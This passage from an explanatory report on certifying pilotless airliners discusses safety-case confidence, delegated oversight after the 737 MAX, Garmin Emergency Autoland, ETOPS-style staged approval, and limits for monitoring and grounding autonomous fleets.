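That average is worse than the estimated eight for two-pilot flights. Halving the claimed rate to two would reduce the average only to about 12, while halving the doubt would reduce it to about nine. Applicants would therefore often gain more from better evidence than from a better design.

But it is hard to know whether "99% sure" means anything. Weather forecasters can check their confidence against the next day's weather, but someone who assesses airliners may never see a case proved wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a whole case. It cites a survey of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. The paper still uses the method, on the expectation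 that it will help in comparing cases. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

An authority could use the numbers to find the weakest part of the argument, not as a pass mark. It could also test its assessors by having them study the case, predict how the system will behave in several hundred new scenarios, and compare their predictions with simulator runs. This would show whether the assessors understood the system and how often they were wrong when they felt sure, though it wouldn't reveal the accident rate. *Understanding* (2026), a development of Assurance 2.0, similarly calls for ways to demonstrate that people understand a case.

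### Who does the judging

Authorities delegate some of the document checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees approve much of the evidence on its behalf. They know the design well, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them. But the company pays them, and the FAA may not see how separate decisions fit together. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA office that oversaw the company had roughly 45 staff, while the delegated unit had about 1,500 Boeing employees.

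After the two 737 MAX accidents, Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the 2020 certification act. The FAA must now individually approve the members of company units that make findings on its behalf, and the act sets penalties for company managers who interfere with their work. For critical features of an airliner, the FAA may not delegate findings until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. That limit would cover assumptions about ground supervisors and cabin crew. An autonomous airliner's riskiest assumptions might concern sensors, weather or training data, so an authority should apply the same limit to them. In 2024, a panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against employees in its unit.

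In Europe, approved design organisations check their own compliance, and EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a project based on how novel and critical the part is and how well the company has performed before. On those criteria, EASA itself would examine nearly all of an autonomous flight control system.

An aviation authority would need enough people able to challenge a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that an adequate case is very hard to write or review. An authority short of reviewers could borrow experts, as the FAA did when it asked specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre to review Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX. Software can check a case for contradictions, but it will not detect that the author left out a hazard such as trucks on the runway. If the authority still cannot find people able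 to challenge the case, it should delay approval rather than delegate more of the work.

Appointing an independent adviser is not enough. *The Nimrod Review* held QinetiQ, the independent adviser, partly responsible for the failed safety case. Reviewers of a pilotless airliner would need the raw data and a way to run the software on their own scenarios. Their pay and future work should not depend on the applicant's approval, and the authority should have to answer their objections in writing before issuing a certificate. Publishing the objections and answers, apart from security details, would let pilots' unions and other authorities check them.

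### Questions for an assessor

1. Does the top claim state the software version, routes, conditions, flights per supervisor and accident rate?
2. Did the authority agree what counts as safe enough before it saw the results?
3. At each step of the argument, could every sub-claim be true and the claim above still be false?
4. Do the crew's actions in 50 incidents that the applicant has not seen all match a listed task?
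5. Where does the case rely on a person to respond, and has anyone measured how quickly and how often people get it right?
6. Which assumption supports the most claims, and what happens if it is wrong?
7. What did the team trying to defeat the case find? If it found nothing, did it have enough time, access and skill?
8. Could any open risk destroy the aircraft, whatever the proportion of risks already closed?
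9. Which findings did the applicant's own employees approve, and who rechecked them?
10. Can the assessors predict what the system will do in scenarios they have not seen?
11. Which events in service would show that the case is wrong, and who must stop the flights if one occurs?

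## Approving autonomy in stages

An authority that cannot yet judge the safety case for a pilotless airliner can approve a smaller step, monitor it in service and then allow more. Authorities have already approved aircraft that fly and land with nobody at the controls. All are small, and they fly this way only as a last resort or on short local flights.

### Landing when the pilot collapses

Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it if the pilot no longer can. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself after a long period without action from the pilot, after erratic flying, or after a loss of cabin pressure that has triggered an automatic descent.

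The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes the emergency landing sequence. The system waits up to 10 seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic trigger, so a conscious pilot can cancel it. It then sets the transponder to the emergency code, broadcasts a Mayday and flies straight ahead for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. Next, it ranks the airports within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter, using factors such as runway length, wind and weather. Satellite signals guide the approach, and a radio altimeter helps the system time when to raise the nose before touchdown. The aircraft brakes to a stop on the runway, and many types then shut down their engines automatically.

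Emergency Autoland does much less than an airline crew. It cannot detect other aircraft, and it will land even if something is blocking the runway. Franklin (2021) explained to European pilots in *Emergency Autoland* that the system announces its plans to controllers but cannot follow their instructions. Some aircraft carry older software that may select a closed runway. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, an aircraft that loses its satellite signal flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

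#### Why authorities accepted this

Garmin's automatic landing system should be judged against an aircraft that has no working pilot. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this situation is "post-catastrophic", because such a flight would probably end in a crash anyway. Airliners that land automatically in fog need two or three of each critical component and a specially equipped runway. Straub said that reliability of one failure in a billion would have made Garmin's system too expensive for small aircraft. The FAA and EASA generally agreed to relax the standard, though neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed. Garmin still had to analyse the system's failures and test it extensively in flight. Flight tests began in 2014, and the first fully automatic landing came nearly two years later.

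Under aviation doctors' 1% rule, a system that failed in one emergency landing out of 1,000 would cut the risk of a crash from a lone pilot's collapse to one in a billion per hour. If the world's airlines used the same system for every landing, about 39,000 of their 39 million flights a year would crash. Even a system that failed one time in ten would be well worth having in an emergency.

When the FAA first approved the system, the analyst Richard Aboulafia told Aerospace America that it "could be a back door to standard automated flying". That route seems narrow, because the argument for relaxing the standard applies only when neither a healthy pilot nor a properly assured system could fly instead. Garmin's spokeswoman told the same magazine that automation for routine landings would be much tougher to certify.

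#### The approvals

The Piper M600, a six-seat turboprop, was the first aircraft approved with Garmin Autoland, in May 2020, according to AOPA's *Piper first with Garmin Autoland approval*. The FAA and EASA approved a version for the Daher TBM 940 that July (AIN's *Daher Certifies HomeSafe Autoland in TBM 940* (2020)), and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed within the year. The FAA has since approved Autoland for older King Air turboprops and, in February 2026, for the twin-engine HondaJet Elite II, as Business Jet Interiors' *FAA certification for Emergency Autoland on HondaJet Elite II* (2026) reported.

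From 2025, Pilatus delivered PC-12 PROs with the equipment installed, but owners could not use it until the FAA and EASA approved the function in September 2026, Ryan reported. Days later, the FAA approved Garmin Autoland for another turboprop, the Epic E1000 AX, whose passengers can start the system from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). That approval also activated the system in aircraft Epic had already delivered (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*). Installing equipment first and activating it later would suit airliners too, because it leaves time for silent running.

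Emergency autoland does not seem to have needed its own special condition for approval, at least in Europe. EASA's (2026) data sheet for the TBM family lists special conditions for the autothrottle and for automatic stability protection, but none that names emergency autoland.

#### The one real use

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Emergency Autoland system began a descent, chose an airport near Denver, announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and landed the plane safely. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, though, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Their company said they left the system on because of the cloud, ice, mountains and unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready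 to take over. While it was on, they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The tower cleared the King Air to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

The flight manual supplement limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Garmin had assumed that nobody in the seat would be able to fly, so it had given little thought to what a conscious pilot might want, such as control of the radio. The FAA said it was investigating, and Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

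Using the system this way also undermines the reason for accepting lower reliability, which was that a plane with an unconscious pilot would otherwise probably crash. Two healthy pilots can land by hand, which nearly always succeeds. The crew may have had good reasons that day, but if pilots come to use a last resort for convenience, its risk could rise without any change to the software.

Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026) reported that this was still the only recorded real activation. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The system has also come on when nobody needed it. In September 2024, an object hit a Cirrus jet on approach to Austin, Texas, and the system came on twice for ten seconds, but the pilot landed normally.

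### What controllers want settled

Air traffic controllers support these systems because they are likely to save lives, but object that there is little agreement on how the systems should behave. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper with a draft policy, points out that ICAO has no standards for them, so each manufacturer decides what its aircraft will do. After a loss of pressure, Garmin's default is a 90-degree left turn. An Airbus A350 following its programmed route moves about three nautical miles to the right of that route, and European and North Atlantic procedures are different again. A controller with several aircraft nearby has to know which manoeuvre to expect.

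Sources disagree even on whether Garmin's system can follow instructions from the collision-avoidance equipment. It can according to IFATCA's paper, but not according to the British and American notices. If the notices are right, another aircraft could climb or descend on the assumption that the Garmin-controlled aircraft was doing the opposite.

At advisory meetings for two European research projects, controllers asked who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart when one aircraft picks its own path, and they got no definitive answer. One of the projects, the Airbus-led SOLO, studies how an airliner with an incapacitated crew would get itself to a runway. Controllers asked whether the aircraft could repeat a radio message on request, but SOLO had not considered that function. The aircraft repeats its messages automatically, and its designers expect controllers to catch one of the repeats,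 but some are sent on an emergency frequency that many controllers do not monitor.

SOLO's simulations also tested when to stop other traffic from using the runway. German participants tried stopping it when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and a Spanish group suggested 50. At 180 knots those distances take about 8 and 17 minutes, so an airport that handles 40 landings an hour would lose roughly 6 or 11 of them. That is tolerable in a rare emergency, but no busy airport would accept pilotless airliners that needed the same treatment on ordinary flights. IFATCA also thought the simulations were unrealistically perfect, because the controllers taking part knew what would happen.

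### Flights with no pilot aboard

China has gone further than any other country in letting the public fly without a pilot. EHang's two-seat EH216-S holds Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *EVTOL made by China's EHang completes demo flight in downtown Shanghai* (2025). The American projects have received much less approval.

| Developer | Aircraft or system | Granted by early December 2026 | Apparently not granted |
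|---|---|---|---|
| EHang | Two-seat electric aircraft monitored from the ground | Chinese approval of the design, production and individual aircraft; certificates for two companies to sell flights | US or European type certificate |
| Wisk (owned by Boeing) | Four-seat electric air taxi with no pilot aboard | Permission for test flights | Type certificate |
| Reliable Robotics | Automation of all phases of flight, first for the Cessna Caravan | FAA acceptance of its certification plan in 2023 | Approval of the finished system |
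| Merlin | Automation for existing aircraft | A New Zealand review of how it verified its software | Approval of the finished system |

The Chinese operating certificates cover tourism and sightseeing in Guangzhou and Hefei, as FLYING Magazine's *China Approves Passenger Operations With Self-Flying Electric Aircraft* reported. EHang said it had made more than 40,000 test flights. Even if none had failed, those tests would only support a failure rate of at most about one in 13,000 flights, so the approval must have relied heavily on other evidence.

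EHang's certificates show that an authority can write rules for carrying passengers without a pilot. They show little about airliners, because an airliner over the Atlantic cannot land as soon as something goes wrong, as an aircraft that flies a short, known route and lands vertically usually can.

Reliable Robotics intends its system for everyday use, so it is not asking for the allowances that Garmin received. It is designing the system to meet both the safety requirements for small aeroplanes in normal service and the existing automatic landing standards, which makes its project a more useful test for airliners than Garmin's. A pilot will first use the system on board, and the company then plans to move that pilot to the ground with the same legal responsibility. Brandon Suarez, a vice president there, told The Air Current that aviation already assigns responsibility in this way "and we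 don't want to change it".

Airbus has tested automation on full-size airliners, but only as research. Its ATTOL project (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), which ended in 2020, used cameras and image recognition to guide an A350 without radio beams. About 450 of more than 500 flights collected video. Six flights, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automation with pilots aboard. Thirty landings without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in ten landings. DragonFly, which Airbus announced in 2023, added automatic diversion in an emergency and help with taxiing. These trials showed that the technology could work on an airliner, but not how often it would fail.

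### A margin earned over the ocean

Aviation has a model for widening an approval as evidence accumulates. From 1953, US rules required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. Authorities lengthened that limit as engines proved more reliable, under rules known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations).

They judged this by how often engines shut down in flight. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the longest permitted diversion, assuming the two failures are independent.

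| Longest diversion | Available in the US from | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours, for the design | Chance of losing the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 (330 minutes in this example) | 2007 | 0.01 | About 1 in 18,000 |

Engines had to improve faster than the distance grew, so passengers flew further from airports without facing more risk on each diversion. General rules for flights more than three hours from an airport came 22 years after the first extension. Approval also required systems such as cargo fire suppression to last for the whole diversion, and each airline had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft properly.

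Authorities later accepted testing in place of some service experience. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, the FAA approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, after a test programme that included 1,000 flights to simulate airline use. Authorities could accept this because they had learned from a decade of twin-engine flying which faults to test for.

#### How much of this applies to software

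ETOPS worked because single engine shutdowns happen often enough to count and rarely hurt anyone. A fleet at the limit for three-hour diversions would have about 20 shutdowns per million engine hours. An authority can estimate that rate within a year or two, and it knows how a single shutdown relates to a disaster.

Autonomous software would need a similar warning event, such as a run-time monitor rejecting an output, a backup taking over or a supervisor correcting a decision. These events can be counted, but nobody knows how many outputs the monitor would reject for each faulty one it missed. The record might also contain almost nothing about rare decisions, such as how to respond to smoke.

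The bigger difference is that two engines on one aircraft usually fail for separate reasons. ETOPS rules help keep these failures separate by restricting the same mechanic from working on both engines in one maintenance visit. Copies of the same software, however, share the same flaws. In 2015, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to restart the electrical systems of Boeing 787s periodically, because a counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all four main units had been switched on together, they could all shut down at once in flight, and 247 days of trouble-free operation would not have revealed the problem.

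A fleet of 1,000 pilotless airliners, each flying 10 hours a day, would have about 417 in the air on average. A bad database update or a particular pattern of false satellite signals could affect many of them within minutes. Past flying hours are weak evidence of the risk of such an event if its trigger has not yet occurred.

The ETOPS approach therefore applies in part to autonomous flight control. An authority could use service records to relax limits on frequent tasks such as finding the runway or understanding routine radio calls. For rare decisions and faults that affect the whole fleet, it would still have to rely on design, dissimilar backups, and not changing every aircraft at once.

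### A plausible order of steps

Each step should produce evidence for the next, and airlines should be able to reverse any step. That is a reason to keep cockpits in early aircraft even after airlines could legally fly them without pilots.

#### More automatic functions, with two pilots

Airlines can start with automation that pilots supervise. Existing rules allow this, as Embraer's automatic take-off shows, and pilots can catch the system's mistakes while it accumulates flight hours. Benefits such as better runway performance or fewer unstable approaches can cover the cost of the work even if airliners never fly without pilots.

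However, pilots who mostly watch get less practice and may react slowly when they have to take over. Their presence also makes the automation's record look better than it is, because when a pilot corrects the aircraft early, no one sees what the automation would have done. Airlines would need to record each intervention and work out the likely outcome without it. The King Air flight suggests that designers may also misjudge when pilots will choose to let the system carry on.

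#### Cargo before passengers

Freighters carry fewer people than passenger airliners, and a small turboprop carrying parcels between minor airports puts few others at risk. A fleet of 100 freighters flying eight hours a day would log about 292,000 hours a year, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in about 97,000 hours.

The argument weakens as the aircraft gets bigger. In 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam, killing all four people aboard and 39 on the ground. An authority also could not justify a much lower standard for large freighters because they share airports and airspace with passenger flights.

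Cargo flights also provide no evidence about cabin smoke, sick passengers or evacuations, so an applicant moving from cargo to passengers would have to test separately how the system handles them. A freighter has nobody in the cabin to smell a fire, which may be a reason to develop better sensors before passengers depend on them.

#### One pilot in cruise

This was the first step that manufacturers proposed to EASA. It would save airlines money on long flights, but to be safe, the aircraft would have to cope if the pilot collapsed, which is a large part of what a pilotless airliner must do.

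EASA's study found no way to show that flying with one pilot in current cockpits was as safe as flying with two. Solving problems such as the lone pilot's fatigue would also not help develop a pilotless aircraft. Controllers who took part in the Spanish SOLO trials did not support single-pilot flights without help from airline staff on the ground. An authority could reasonably skip single-pilot flight and develop the emergency automation with two pilots aboard instead.

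#### Supervision from the ground

Making a licensed person on the ground responsible for a flight fits existing law better than having nobody in charge. The first flights could have one supervisor each and stay over land, close to suitable airports, with a pilot still aboard. The pilot would take over only when necessary and would not otherwise assist, so that flight records showed how often the supervisor and the system needed the pilot to intervene.

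The limits, such as the number of flights per supervisor and the longest time the aircraft may be without a working data link, could then work like diversion times in ETOPS. An authority could raise each limit as the rate of interventions fell. For example, if a supervisor had to act once in 200 flight hours at first and later only once in 2,000, the lower rate might justify more flights per supervisor, provided that the remaining cases were not harder and that storms did not cause many of them at once.

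However, this arrangement adds the risks of relying on a data link and on a supervisor who may get bored, and ICAO's operating standards may not apply until 2030. It also saves no money while each flight has both its own supervisor and a pilot aboard. A manufacturer would have to fund this stage for years, which is probably the strongest commercial reason to start with small cargo aircraft.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and updates

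Authorities continue to oversee an aircraft design after issuing its type certificate. US manufacturers must already report certain dangerous faults to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and authorities can order repairs or ground a fleet. Authorities would also need reports on ordinary flights under autonomous control, including poor decisions that turned out well by luck.

Each aircraft with Garmin's system notifies the company by satellite when an emergency landing starts. A pilotless airliner could report every monitor alarm, use of a backup, lost link and supervisor correction in the same way. Authorities should receive the raw records directly, since a company's summary might leave out an important pattern.

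#### Limits that stop the flights

An authority cannot use fatal accidents as its main signal of safety because they are too rare. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, completes 365,000 hours a year. At today's accident rate, it would average about 0.03 fatal accidents in that time, so a dangerous system could easily operate for years without one.

More frequent events give earlier warning. Suppose that, according to the safety case, the backup takes over once in 100,000 hours, so the fleet should see three or four cases a year. If nine or more cases in a year triggered a review, there would be a false alarm in only about one year out of 80. If the true rate were three times as high as expected, the rule would trigger a review within a year about three times out of four. Under ETOPS, US airlines must similarly review their operation and report to the FAA if their average engine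 shutdown rate over 12 months rises above a set limit.

Some events should stop flights after a single case. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Backup takes over more often than the safety case claimed | Fewer flights per supervisor while engineers investigate |
| Supervisor corrects a wrong decision that no monitor had noticed | Review of all similar decisions across the fleet |
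| One cause disables the main system and its backup | Stop all flights that use that version |
| Aircraft leaves its operational domain without detecting it | Stop flights on the affected routes or in those conditions |

The airline and the authority should also agree in advance on what happens if the authority halts autonomous flights. Aircraft in the air would still have to land, and those without cockpits would then be stranded. Even if its aircraft had cockpits, an airline that had laid off its pilots could not quickly return to using them. The more it depended on the system, the more pressure the authority would face to let it continue. The FAA has acted despite disruption before, when it withdrew the single-pilot exemption for Citations, but those owners could hire a second pilot.

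#### Approving a new version

When conventional code changes, engineers normally trace which functions the change touches and retest only those, which is a reasonable way to limit the work of approval. This method does not work for a retrained network because every weight may have changed. The applicant would have to repeat the full set of tests, including scenarios that its engineers had never seen.

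The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices describe planned changes and their tests in advance, then make those changes without a new application. An aviation authority could allow the same for small updates, such as adding images of newly listed airports, but should exclude any change to how the system makes decisions.

Releasing an update to a few aircraft first helps catch only common faults. Ten aircraft flying 10 hours a day for a month log 3,000 hours, enough to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours but not one that occurs once in 100,000. Frequent updates also limit how many hours each version flies. If 100 aircraft receive a new version every three months, each version flies about 91,000 hours, which, without a failure, supports a claim of at most one failure in about 30,000 hours. Learned components should therefore change rarely, even if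 known minor weaknesses remain in service longer.

Security fixes cannot always wait, so the authority should also approve an earlier software version that airlines can return to. In November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer on some 6,000 A320-family aircraft, after a JetBlue aircraft suddenly pitched down, injuring people aboard. Airlines corrected most of the fleet within days by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. A pilotless fleet would need such a version ready at all times, and the authority would have to check that it was still safe with current maps, airports and data links.

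Authorities also need to agree on when to ground a fleet. In March 2019 China, EASA and others grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA pledged to share more operational data for rulemaking, streamline approval of advanced technologies, and speed the safe introduction of automated cockpit equipment "to improve crew performance". The FAA's (2026) list also covers cyber threats and interference with satellite navigation. It includes no dates for individual commitments and nothing about removing pilots. Shared service data would still be the natural basis for common limits on when a fleet must stop flying.
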